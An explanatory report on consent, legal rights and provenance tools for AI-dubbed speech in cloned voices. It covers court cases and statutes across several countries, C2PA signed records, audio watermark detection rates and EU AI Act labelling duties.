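A channel owner's settings can put a guest's voice into another language without the guest doing anything. If dubbing is on by default, as on YouTube, the owner may not think to tell the guest. The guest probably agreed to be recorded, perhaps only by turning up.

A new language also brings a new audience. Imagine a woman who tells an English-language podcast how she left a violent marriage in Peru. She speaks freely partly because few people in her home town understand English. An accurate Spanish dub in her own voice could reach her former husband and his family, so she might object to it even if she would readily accept an Italian one.

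Hosts should therefore ask guests about each language before recording, separately from the interview form, and send them the dub before it goes public. If a guest refuses a clone but accepts translation, the host can use subtitles or a stock voice. If the woman from Peru doesn't want Spanish speakers to hear her story, the host has to switch off both the dub and any Spanish subtitles. A platform could help by keeping dubs of videos with more than one speaker private until the owner confirms that everyone has agreed.

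### Children

A child can enjoy recording a video without understanding how a clone of their voice might be used in ten years. Parents usually decide for them, but on a family channel the parent may earn money from the dub, which gives them a reason to consent that has nothing to do with the child's interests.

A clone of a child's voice made at age nine could still sound nine when the person is thirty. Short permissions therefore suit children better. Each should cover one video and a few languages, rule out training other models on the voice, and require the clone to be deleted when the work is finished. The child should be able to refuse even if a parent agrees, and to have the dubs removed once they are an adult.

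SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement prohibits producers from using a child's digital replica to show the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. This ban covers only that abuse, so an ordinary dub needs the other limits too.

### The dead

Alain Dorval was Sylvester Stallone's French dubbing actor for decades. *An Actor Died. Months Later... His Voice Came Back* (Elmarhar, 2026) recounts how software recreated Dorval's voice months after he died. For French audiences who grew up with Rocky and Rambo, Dorval's voice was Stallone's. A French-speaking clone of Stallone's own voice would be closer to the American original but might sound like an impostor to them.

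Stallone's permission wouldn't cover Dorval's voice, and Dorval could no longer approve new lines. A living actor who would otherwise take over the role also has an interest.

The 2023 American contract covers consent after a performer's death, although it wasn't written for French dubbing actors. Consent that performers gave while alive remains valid after death unless they explicitly limited it, so those who don't want their replica used after they die need to put that in writing. If they gave no consent, the producer must ask the representative who holds their rights, or the union if it can't find one.

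A dead actor's relatives may know what the actor would have wanted, but they may also need the money or disagree among themselves. Old recordings are weak evidence of consent to cloning. When Dorval dubbed *Rocky* in the 1970s, he agreed to perform that script and could hardly have imagined a clone. Even if the family agrees, permission should cover one film at a time, and someone who knew the actor's work should approve the performance, because the actor can no longer ask for another take.

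## Legal rights over a voice speaking another language

Anyone who finds an unwanted dub of themselves online can ask for its removal. Whether a court would order the removal or award money depends on the country and on what is wrong with the dub.

In the unauthorised case, a vitamin company copies the Ohio pharmacist's English video, clones the voice and publishes an accurate Spanish dub beside its advertisements without the pharmacist's permission. In the mistranslated case, the pharmacist agrees in writing to a Spanish dub, but the dubbing company publishes one that changes fifteen milligrams to fifty.

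Most laws about voices depend on whether the speaker gave permission. They often help the pharmacist if the dub was unauthorised, but rarely if it was authorised and mistranslated. In that case, the pharmacist has to rely mainly on older laws about false statements and broken promises.

### Voice rights in American states

The pharmacist's simplest claim against the vitamin company rests on copyright in the video, which the pharmacist wrote and filmed. A copyright owner controls translations as well as copies. A podcast guest or film actor usually owns no copyright in the programme, so they need a right in the voice itself.

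In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that nobody can copyright a voice, because its sounds are not "fixed" as a recording is. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her songs in a car commercial. When her manager refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had permission to use the song, but the court let Midler sue under California law because the agency had deliberately imitated a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

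The reasoning would fit a film star whose cloned voice sells vitamins in Spanish, but not the pharmacist, whose voice few people know. Ohio's own statute also covers voices, but only those with commercial value. Dubbing actors face another difficulty because many of them perform in voices unlike their own, so an imitation may copy the character's brand rather than the performer's identity. IAPP gives the example of Nancy Cartwright, the voice of Bart Simpson.

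Newer state laws deal with simulated voices more directly.

| Law | When it applies | Unauthorised but accurate dub | Authorised but mistranslated dub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | Someone publishes a person's voice, real or simulated, knowing that the person did not authorise it | Covered, even if the speaker isn't famous | Not covered, unless the error takes the dub outside the permission |
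| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Someone uses a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent | Covered if the use is commercial | Not covered if the written consent includes the dub |
| California's AB 2602 and New York's law on replica contracts, both in force since January 2025 | A contract lets a replica replace a performer's work without a reasonably specific description of its uses | No help, because there is no contract | Might cancel a vague permission, but sets no standard of accuracy |
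| California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025 | Someone uses a replica of a dead personality in a film, programme or sound recording without consent from whoever holds the rights | Covers the dead only | No help if the rights holder agreed to the dub |

The Tennessee law best fits dubs made without permission, although a pharmacist in Ohio would have to show that it applies to a company elsewhere. It has exceptions for news, commentary and satire. It also allows film-makers to portray people as themselves, unless the film is intended to give, and does give, the false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. A convincing dub could easily give that impression, but it might be harder to prove that its maker intended it.

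AB 2602 and the New York contract law give a dubbed actor limited protection. Each cancels a contract term only if the replica does work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the term describes the replica's uses too vaguely, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union contract that covers replicas. A studio could argue that a Spanish dub in an American star's cloned voice does not meet the first condition, because a star who speaks no Spanish would never have recorded it in person.

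A federal judge in New York applied the state's older law to cloned voices in *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025). Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They say the buyers promised to use the recordings only for research or test scripts. Lovo, a speech software company, then sold clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

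The judge rejected the actors' trademark claims. He also rejected their argument that the clones' speech infringed copyright in the recordings, since that copyright doesn't stop others from making new sounds that imitate the old ones. But he allowed claims for breach of contract, misuse of the actors' voices and deceptive business practices to continue, along with a narrow copyright claim about the recordings themselves. The ruling didn't decide whether Lovo had broken the law, but it supports the pharmacist in the unauthorised case, at least if the vitamin company used the dub in New York. Lehrman and Sage had no complaint about translation, because the clones spoke whatever Lovo's customers typed.

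Some states also protect voiceprints, which are numerical descriptions of a voice used to identify people. IAPP argued in 2023 that these laws would seldom help voice actors, because speech generators don't typically need voiceprints. That is less certain for cloning systems with a speaker encoder, because a court might consider the encoder's output a voiceprint. Even then, the laws would govern how the company collected the voiceprint, not translation errors such as a wrong dose.

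### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), now before Congress, would give everyone, famous or not, a national right to decide whether others may use a digital replica (a realistic computer-made copy) of their voice or appearance. Senators introduced this version on 20 May 2026. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to McDermott (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*.

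Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). In the second half of November, Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass it (Inquisitr, *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights*, 2026).

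No exception in the bill mentions dubbing or translation, but the definition of a digital replica could exclude some dubs. The copy must appear in a work in which the person "did not actually perform or appear", or in a version of a real performance whose "fundamental character" someone has "materially altered". The pharmacist did appear in the English video, so the vitamin company could argue that an accurate Spanish dub leaves the character of that appearance intact and isn't a digital replica.

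The pharmacist could answer that the Spanish soundtrack is a new sound recording in which they never performed. The company might reply that, as IAPP notes, American copyright law doesn't count a film or video's soundtrack as a sound recording. The bill doesn't resolve this. If the company's reading prevailed, the bill would not require permission for an accurate dub but might require it for one that gave the wrong dose.

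Another gap is that the definition excludes remixing, mastering and digital remastering of material "authorized by the copyright holder". According to the law firm Reed Smith, a carve-out worded this way seems to let copyright holders authorise digital replicas or altered performances using material they own. A film studio owns its soundtrack and mixes dialogue with music for every dub, so it could describe a cloned dub as a remix. That would stretch the meaning of "remix" a long way, because remixing rearranges existing sounds and a clone produces speech that nobody recorded. Still, a sentence on dubbing in the definition would remove the doubt.

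A licence from a living adult would have to be in writing, be signed by that person and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and it could last at most ten years. A child's licence could last at most five years, would need a court's approval and would end when the child turned 18. These rules wouldn't apply where a union contract covering digital replicas governed the licence. After a licence ended, its holder could keep using finished works that it covered, so a dub could stay online after the permission to make new ones had expired.

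The bill would do little for the pharmacist in the mistranslation case. It has no rule about accuracy, and a licence for "a Spanish dub of the painkiller video" arguably covers an inaccurate dub. A licence for "an accurate Spanish translation" would let the pharmacist argue that the company had exceeded its permission. But the company would be liable only if it knew that or deliberately avoided knowing it, and it could still escape liability by removing the dub as soon as practicable after learning of the problem.

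The vitamin company knew from the start that it had no permission. If its dub counts as a replica, it would owe the pharmacist either $25,000 or the pharmacist's losses plus the company's profits from the dub, whichever is greater. The company would still be liable if it included a notice that AI had made the voice.

A platform such as YouTube would normally become liable only after receiving a notice or court order. It would then have to remove the dub and any later uploads that matched it. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* presents the 2026 version's counter-notice procedure as a protection for free speech. An uploader who contested a removal would have to sign a notarized statement. The platform could then restore the dub after at least 14 days, unless the speaker sued. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces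 the NO FAKES Act* notes that anyone who knowingly made a false counter-notice would risk paying $25,000 or more, and that failing to consider the main points in good faith would count as knowing. Speakers who sent false notices would face the same penalty, which might deter a podcaster from denying a permission they had given and forgotten.

The bill would exempt replicas in genuine news and public affairs coverage if they are relevant to the subject covered, so a broadcaster could dub a president's speech in the president's cloned voice without consent. The English clip of Milei at Davos might qualify. The exemption does not separately require the dub to be accurate, although a court could decide that a badly distorted speech is not genuine news. Documentaries would also be exempt, unless the replica leads viewers to believe that the person took part in an authentic recording.

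The federal bill would leave most existing state claims in place. It would override state claims about replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025. Byte Back (2026) concludes that the ELVIS Act would probably survive for this reason. California's AB 1836 took effect one day before the cut-off. The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment. It would create liability for conduct under a contract only if the parties signed that contract after enactment, so performers who have already signed broad replica clauses would gain little from it.

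### Personality rights and voice data in Europe

Many European countries protect a person's voice as part of their personality, alongside their name and image. German courts derive this protection from the constitution and the civil code. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for using an AI imitation of the voice of Bruce Willis's German dubbing actor in two videos. The sum represented the licence fee the actor could have charged. A speaker would have much the same claim over an accurate dub that used their cloned voice without permission.

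In France, article 9 of the Civil Code protects private life, and courts have extended it to the voice. French criminal law also forbids publishing AI-made speech that represents a person's words without their consent, unless the use of AI is obvious or the publisher states it. A clear label could defeat a criminal charge in France but would not be a defence under the American bill.

Speakers often have to find out who made a dub before they can sue. The actor Denis Podalydès filed a complaint after a YouTube channel published, and earned money from, dozens of videos that used an AI imitation of his voice. A Paris court ordered Google to identify the channel's creator, according to the OECD's *French Actor Denis Podalydès Sues Over AI-Generated Deepfake Voice on YouTube* (2026). The order helps him bring a claim but doesn't decide its outcome.

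The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, including recordings that could identify them. A company that builds a voice clone is processing such information and needs a legal ground. Consent is one, but a company can also rely on its "legitimate interests" if the speaker's interests don't outweigh them. Stricter rules, which usually require explicit consent, apply to biometric data only when the company uses it to identify someone uniquely. A dubbing company could argue that it wants to copy the pharmacist's voice, not to identify the pharmacist.

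The regulation may be more useful than other voice laws when the translation is wrong. It requires personal data to be accurate, and IAPP lists correction among the rights the regulation gives voice actors. Suppose a pharmacist in Lyon consents to a Spanish dub, and the dub recommends fifty milligrams in their voice, a dose the pharmacist never mentioned. The dub contains false information about what an identifiable person said, so the pharmacist could demand a correction without proving that anyone was careless. On YouTube, that would mean replacing or deleting the dub. This argument is untested for dubs, and national exemptions for journalism could defeat it when the dub is of news.

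The GDPR wouldn't help the pharmacist in Ohio much against an American company. It applies to companies outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU, or monitor their behaviour there, and handle their data in doing so.

Denmark's government has proposed a more specific right. Its 2025 draft amendment to the Copyright Act would forbid anyone to publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without consent, until 50 years after that person's death. There are exceptions, including for satire and social criticism. The vitamin company's dub would clearly breach this rule, but the authorised dub would not, whether or not its translation is accurate, because the rule depends on consent. The draft set a target start date of 31 March 2026, so a speaker would need to check whether parliament has enacted the right, and in what form, before relying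 on it.

### The French actors' claim

The 25 French dubbing actors who challenged Fish Audio and VoiceDub, two American platforms, have used several of these arguments together. Eight of them sent letters to both companies in January 2026, demanding the removal of their cloned voices and €20,000 each. Another seventeen joined later. They include the French voices of Julia Roberts, Richard Gere and Angelina Jolie. According to del Amo, their lawyers made these arguments:

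- A performer's voice is part of their identity, which article 9 of the Civil Code protects.
- It is also biometric data, so the GDPR requires explicit and informed consent before anyone captures, processes or stores it.
- The platforms compete unfairly by profiting from the actors' reputations and professional investment.
- Actors license a performance for one particular work, not for training AI models.
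- French law applies to American companies that market their services to people in France.

VoiceDub agreed to remove the clones in February. Fish Audio followed in the spring, and del Amo writes that it withdrew 47 voice models. The OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* (2026) attributes the 47 removals to the two platforms together. Del Amo's account seems more reliable because it gives the order of events, while the OECD entry is a short AI-generated summary. Both depend on other news reports.

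The companies took the models down after receiving letters, and no judge ruled that they had broken French law. The 25 demands, at €20,000 each, total €500,000, and neither company had paid by the time del Amo wrote in November. The actors' lawyer, Jonathan Elkaim, hopes to set a precedent and even to have the platforms banned from operating in France if they refuse to follow the law.

The arguments based on Article 9 and unfair competition look stronger than the one based on biometric data, for the reason a dubbing company would give in the pharmacist's case. Del Amo doesn't report how the platforms answered any of these arguments. The companies may have decided that deleting a few dozen voices would cost less than defending them.

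A source speaker could use most of these arguments against an unauthorised dub. The unfair competition argument would suit an actor or a professional podcaster better than a pharmacist, who doesn't earn a living from their voice. None of these arguments would help much if the speaker had agreed to the dub and objected only to the translation.

### Rulings in China and India

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided a claim of this kind in full, ruling for Yin, a voice artist who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The company passed the recordings to a software developer, which used them to build a text-to-speech voice. China's Civil Code protects voices in a similar way to portraits. The court held that this protection extends to an AI voice if people can recognise the person from its tone, intonation and style of pronunciation.

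The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that the copyright didn't include the right to let others clone Yin's voice. The two companies had to pay 250,000 yuan. The business whose app offered the voice to the public paid no damages, because it had obtained the product legitimately and wasn't at fault.

A film studio in China therefore can't assume that owning a film entitles it to dub the star into another language in a cloned voice. The judgment is less useful to a speaker who has permitted the clone, because Yin's case was about a lack of consent.

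In India, the Bombay High Court ordered several online services in July 2024 to stop offering tools that could turn any recording into an imitation of the singer Arijit Singh's voice. The court treated his voice and singing style as part of his personality rights. It made the order before any trial, so the order was temporary and didn't settle the law. The court also stressed Singh's celebrity, so an Indian film star could use the order against an unauthorised dub more easily than someone who isn't famous.

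### The British performers' campaign

British law gives people no general right over their voice. Performers can sue for "passing off", but they must show a reputation, a misrepresentation to the public and resulting harm, according to IAPP. A famous actor might be able to show all three if an advertisement used an unauthorised dub. The pharmacist would fail to show a reputation. John Enser, a lawyer at CMS, said performers have "no direct protections" against digital replicas, Inquisitr reported. He thought that anyone who made a deepfake with an actor's voice had probably infringed somebody's rights, but that those rights might belong to a film studio rather than the actor.

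On 30 November 2026, the performers' union Equity published an open letter asking Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, to create "personality rights". Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett and Judi Dench were among those who signed. Inquisitr gives Equity's figure of more than 5,000 members, while *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026) reports more than 6,000 people. The public could also sign, which may explain the difference.

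Equity's proposal covers appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Professional performers would own a right to license their likeness for agreed uses and periods. Everyone, including politicians and private citizens, could object to unauthorised replicas and to false attribution.

Unauthorised dubs would clearly fall under the objection to replicas. The objection to false attribution could matter more to someone whose authorised dub is mistranslated, because the dub credits them with a statement they never made. But Parliament could draft that objection to cover only unauthorised replicas, which would leave the pharmacist no better off.

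The culture department said it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", and that a consultation on digital replicas would begin before the end of 2026. When Inquisitr reported this, it was not clear whether Nandy or the government had replied to the letter itself. The statement doesn't commit the department to a law, and British performers still have to rely on contracts, copyright and passing off.

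### When the speaker agreed but the words are wrong

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided a case about a mistranslated dub in a cloned voice. The closest precedents concern altered quotations, edited video and ordinary dubbing.

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court considered when a false quotation can be defamatory. The journalist Janet Malcolm had quoted the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson as saying that colleagues had considered him an "intellectual gigolo". Masson denied saying this, and the phrase did not appear in more than 40 hours of taped interviews.

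The justices recognised that journalists tidy up speech, so deliberately altering a person's words doesn't amount to a knowing falsehood unless it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". A jury found for Malcolm in 1994, but the rule still stands.

This rule suits dubbing because a court can compare meanings even though translation changes every word. Replacing "a big problem" with "a serious problem" would rarely matter, but changing fifteen milligrams to fifty clearly would. A federal appeals court applied the rule to video in *Price v. Stossel* (2010). The television network ABC had broadcast a preacher saying he owned a mansion and a yacht, without showing that he was speaking as an imaginary character. The quotation was accurate, but the court compared what viewers understood with what the preacher had meant in his sermon.

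Ambiguous sentences would be harder to judge. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had protected a magazine that chose one reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous government report. It refused to extend that protection to Malcolm, because readers take quotation marks to mean the speaker's own words, not the writer's interpretation. If a dub turned a Japanese manager's "That's a little difficult" into "No, we can't accept," the dubbing company would argue that every translation is an interpretation and that viewers know this. The manager would answer that a cloned voice works like quotation marks, though no direct test has shown that listeners hear it that way.

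A claim for defamation also requires damage to the speaker's reputation. The pharmacist has a good case on this point, since a dangerous dose suggests incompetence. The car maker's chief executive has a weaker case at first, because "We can rule out closing fifty plants" makes her sound reassuring. Her reputation suffers only if she closes some of them and people call her a liar. A dub that makes a politician sound more moderate may do no damage that defamation law recognises, even if it misleads voters.

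The speaker must also prove fault. An American public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. If software makes a dub and nobody listens to it before publication, there may be nobody who had that knowledge or those doubts. Fault would be much easier to prove against a company that ignores a specific complaint and publishes the dub again. A private person like the pharmacist generally needs to show only carelessness, and publishing advice on doses without having anyone check the Spanish looks careless.

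The dubbing company could also argue that the pharmacist consented to publication. That consent should protect it only for what the pharmacist agreed to, a translation of their own advice. If the platform made the dub itself, it might rely on Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what others post. But the law doesn't protect material the website helped to create, and the platform's software changed the pharmacist's "fifteen" to "fifty".

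False light is a privacy claim that doesn't require damage to reputation. The speaker must show that the publisher widely publicised a false impression that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and either knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The claim could help a pacifist whose dub praises a war to an audience that supports it. Ohio recognises false light, but New York and Texas do not. Carelessness isn't enough, so the pharmacist would probably do better with defamation.

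In each of the original two cases, some legal claims would be more useful than others. If a dub is accurate, the speaker can call almost nothing about it false, except any suggestion that they chose to make it. The vitamin company might have suggested this by placing the pharmacist beside its advertisements.

Copyright may not help a performer whose words are changed by dubbing, as *Garcia v. Google* (2015) shows. Cindy Lee Garcia took a small part in what she thought was an adventure film. The producer instead used her scene in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic film, and dubbed over her lines so that she seemed to ask whether Muhammad was a child molester. She received death threats. The appeals court refused to order YouTube to remove the film, finding that she had no copyright in her five-second performance. It was not asked to rule on her other complaints against the producer. The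 dubbing was in English and did not use a cloned voice, but Garcia had agreed to act and then appeared to say something she never said.

Many other countries give authors and performers moral rights, including a right to object to changes that harm their reputation. The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances, which took effect in 2020, extends this right to film actors in the countries that have joined it. Under an agreed statement attached to the treaty, dubbing in the normal course of business doesn't in itself count as a harmful modification if the performer has authorised the use. Actors can object only to changes that "objectively, are seriously prejudicial to the performer's reputation in a substantial way".

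Negotiators finished the treaty in 2012, before studios could clone voices well, and probably had ordinary dubs in mind, but their wording can still be applied to cloned ones. An actor who authorised a dub couldn't object merely because it exists or contains a clumsy line, but could object if it turned a plea for mercy into a racist insult. The pharmacist may not count as a performer under the treaty, because they were giving advice and not performing a literary or artistic work. As the author of the talk, they might instead have a moral right in its text, though American law gives authors of talks and videos no such right.

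A contract claim is the most dependable remedy for a mistranslation, provided that the contract covers accuracy. Suppose a pharmacist's dubbed video gives the wrong dose. If the dubbing company promised a correct translation checked by a second, bilingual pharmacist, the error is a breach even if the company acted in good faith. The pharmacist in the video could recover the cost of a new dub and perhaps compensation for lost business. Courts are more reluctant to award money for a damaged reputation under a contract, so the contract should also require the company to withdraw a faulty dub and publish a correction.

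Creators who use a free platform tool seldom have a promise that the translation will be accurate. YouTube warns them that translations may be wrong, and a court could treat that warning as part of the agreement. An interview guest may have no contract with the platform at all. If a dub reverses what the guest said, they would have to ask the channel owner to take it down, or sue for defamation or false light and prove fault.

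## Labels, watermarks and signed records of origin

People have to know that a recording is dubbed before they can complain about the dub. Viewers may learn this from a label, and software may detect it from a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the sound, or from a provenance record, which is signed data attached to the file that states who made the file and how.

| Tool | Who adds it | Who reads it | What it establishes |
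|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The creator or the platform | Anyone watching or listening | The publisher's own statement that AI was involved |
| Watermark | The maker of the speech software | Software with the matching detector | That the sound probably came from a particular system |
| Signed record | The software or company that exports the file | Software that checks such records | That a particular certificate holder signed these statements about this exact file |

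The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls the records Content Credentials.

### Making and checking a C2PA record

Suppose a dubbing company makes a Spanish version of the pharmacist's video. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes how software records an AI edit to an existing file. For the dub, the steps would be:

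1. **Source file.** The record begins with an "opened" action that points to the English video as the "parent". If the English video has a record of its own, the new record includes it.
2. **Editing action.** The next entry gives the type of edit, the time and the program used, and marks the result as AI-generated or partly so. Code that Google (2026) published for version 2.4 of the standard supports a "translated" action with fields for the source and target languages. The entry can also specify which audio track the AI replaced, and between which seconds.
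3. **File fingerprint.** The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It skips the part of the file that holds the record itself.
4. **Signature.** The company signs the record with a private key. A matching certificate lets others check the signature, and an outside service can add a time-stamp.

To check the dub, software first confirms that the signature is valid and that nobody has revoked the certificate. C2PA (2025) compares its trust system to the one behind secure websites, in which recognised authorities vouch for certificate holders. The software then recomputes the file's fingerprint and compares it with the one in the signed record. If somebody changed *quince* to *cincuenta* in the soundtrack after the company signed, the two won't match.

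The software also checks the English video's record, if there is one, but it can't check that video's fingerprint because the dub doesn't contain the original file. Anyone who wants to confirm which recording the company translated needs a copy of the original. If the pharmacist's phone made no record, the software reports the source's origin as unknown but can still accept the dub's record, according to the C2PA specification.

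A valid record doesn't prove that its contents are true. A company with a proper certificate could sign a false statement that the pharmacist had agreed to the dub. The current specifications also fall short of their own security goals, so a court or newsroom shouldn't rely on a record alone.

At least one dubbing company, Deepdub, already adds C2PA records to the finished dubs from its managed service, to show that AI produced the audio and which parts of the file this applies to. It doesn't add them to speech that customers generate through its programming interfaces, because that audio is streamed in formats that often have nowhere to store a record. A dub made with Deepdub's technology may therefore have no C2PA record.

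### Linking the translation and the consent document

A C2PA record could link a dub to most of the material a reviewer needs. The table shows which existing fields could do this and what is missing.

| Material | Existing field | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| English recording | Parent file | The recording itself, which someone has to keep |
| Spanish script | "Input" entry with embedded text | A shared way to mark the script as approved |
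| Voice sample | "Input" entry for a reference file | A statement of what the speaker allowed |
| Human involvement | Level of human oversight | The reviewer's languages and decision |
| Consent document | Custom metadata | Shared fields for languages, uses, end date and withdrawal |

C2PA designed the "input" entry for material given to an AI system, such as a written prompt. A script that speech software reads aloud fits that description, although the C2PA paper doesn't give it as an example.

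C2PA's *Content Credentials* allows any kind of field in custom metadata, so the dubbing company could already include a reference number and a fingerprint for the pharmacist's consent form. Anyone with a copy of the form could confirm that it was the right one, and the pharmacist's address and fee would stay private. But another company's software couldn't interpret those fields. Companies would need to agree on an extension before their software could automatically block a Portuguese dub when the form allows only Spanish. The extension should include a link to the current status of the consent, because a record signed in March can't show that the pharmacist withdrew consent in June.

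The signature on the record is also the company's, not the speaker's. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes an extension that lets a named person document their relationship to a file independently of the software that made the record. The pharmacist could use it to sign the finished Spanish dub. A shared field for approval would still help, because a signature that only identifies the speaker doesn't show whether they accept the translation.

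### How audio watermarks work

A watermark is part of the sound, so it can survive when a file loses its attached data. AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta and their colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two neural networks trained together. One takes a recording and produces a very quiet signal of the same length, which the software adds to the speech. The other checks audio for that signal.

During training, AudioSeal's developers penalised signals that people would be likely to hear. They also compressed and edited the audio before passing it to the detector, so that it learned to find the signal anyway. Because they added the signal to only parts of some recordings, the detector also learned to locate it. It gives a separate estimate for each of the 16,000 samples in a second of sound. AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different codes, enough to identify a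 version of the software but too few to identify each of millions of dubs.

Google's SynthID converts sound into a spectrogram, adds a watermark to it and converts the result back into sound. Google says it designed the watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed. Google's 2023 announcement of the audio version included no detection or false-positive rates.

AudioSeal's developers published detection rates for edited audio. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, their detector found 100% of watermarked clips after MP3 or AAC compression, with 0% false alarms. When they sped up the audio by 25%, it found 99%, again with 0% false alarms. After the edit it handled worst, it found 82% but also flagged 60% of clips that had no watermark. The developers chose the best detection threshold for each kind of edit. A platform can't do that because it doesn't know how someone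 has edited an uploaded clip, so it would probably get worse results.

In *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) independently tested nine watermarking methods and found none that withstood every distortion they tried.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms on a large platform. Suppose a platform checks a million clips, of which 10,000 contain watermarked dubs. A detector that catches 98% of the watermarked clips flags 9,800 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 990,000 clips, it adds 9,900 false alarms, and more than half of the flagged clips have no watermark. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces the false alarms to 990, so about nine in ten flags are correct.

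A clip without a detectable watermark may still be a dub, because some speech programs don't add one and each detector can detect only certain watermarks. For example, AudioSeal's detector wouldn't detect a SynthID watermark.

### Fifteen or fifty milligrams

Suppose the dubbing company exports two Spanish versions of the pharmacist's video, one giving the dose as *quince miligramos* (15 mg) and the other as *cincuenta* (50 mg). Both could be labeled "translated by AI". A watermark detector would find the same hidden signal in both, because the signal doesn't depend on whether the translation is correct.

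Both versions could also have valid C2PA records, each matching its own file's fingerprint. C2PA checks whether the information in a record belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free of tampering. The checks don't cover whether that information is good or bad.

Including the script would let a bilingual reader compare it with the English. But if the script came from a transcript that already had the wrong number, the translation would be wrong even though the signed record accurately showed which script was used.

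The record is more useful after someone finds the mistake. If the company claims that the pharmacist's channel changed the dose after delivery, the pharmacist can produce the signed file containing *cincuenta*. A trusted time-stamp would also show that the file existed before the pharmacist complained. This evidence could help prove a breach of contract.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems professionally, must tell the public when content is a deepfake.

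The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a translation of text as a minor alteration that needs no marking, but realistic speech in a specific person's voice does need marking. A company could therefore leave AI-translated subtitles unmarked but would have to mark a Spanish soundtrack made from the same translation in a cloned voice. The law firm Reed Smith's summary lists "AI-generated translations" among the exclusions without limiting them to text, so a dubbing company that read only that summary could misunderstand its duties.

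The guidelines are less clear on whether an accurate dub is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear "authentic or truthful". An accurate dub may be truthful, but it isn't an authentic recording of the person speaking the new language. One of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is a news podcast that uses clones of its regular presenters and a guest. The Commission also says that content can be a deepfake even if nobody intended to deceive. It wants creators to consider everyone likely to watch, including children and people who know little about AI, so a creator may not be able to rely on the audience knowing that the speaker doesn't speak the language. Professional users should therefore assume that a realistic dub of a real person needs a label.

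The rules affect different dubs in different ways:

- **The pharmacist's video.** The pharmacist uses the dub professionally, so the labelling duty could apply even in Ohio. The Commission covers deployers outside the EU who foresee that people there will see their content, including those who post deepfakes on the open internet.
- **A film or drama.** If a dub counts as a deepfake in an obviously fictional work, the producer can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing. The Commission doesn't count a cloned voice for a fictional character as a deepfake if nobody is deceived about who is speaking.
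- **A political speech.** A dub of a real speech for the news would need an ordinary label. Where content is both informative and creative, the Commission gives priority to its informative character.
- **A live dub.** Providers may be exempt from marking speech that people hear once and nobody records, if marking isn't technically feasible and listeners know that AI is involved. A live broadcast that stays online afterwards wouldn't qualify.

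Checking the translation doesn't remove the duty to label a dub. A publisher can leave the label off an AI-translated article if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, but that exception covers only text. A dub that a bilingual pharmacist has checked word for word could therefore carry the same label as an unchecked one.

The EU's mark won't show consent either. The Commission says companies shouldn't process information about who created the content in order to mark or detect it. A link to the pharmacist's consent form would have to be added separately and comply with data protection law.

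It isn't always clear who the deployer is. The Commission looks at who takes responsibility for deciding to use the AI and for how it is used. On Facebook, the creator requests the translation, so is probably the deployer. With YouTube's default setting, some creators may never have made that decision, so YouTube could arguably be the deployer. A platform that only distributes someone else's dub has no labelling duty under Article 50.

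Deployers' labelling duties began on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of generative systems already on the market. Reed Smith gives 2 February 2027 as the deadline for making different companies' watermark detectors work together. Nobody has to label a deepfake made before 2 August 2026, so the English clip of Milei at Davos is exempt. Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

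### The code of practice

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies meet these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), providers that sign the code combine digitally signed metadata with watermarks that people can't perceive. This combination suits dubs because the metadata can record details of the edit and the watermark is more likely to survive when someone shares the clip.

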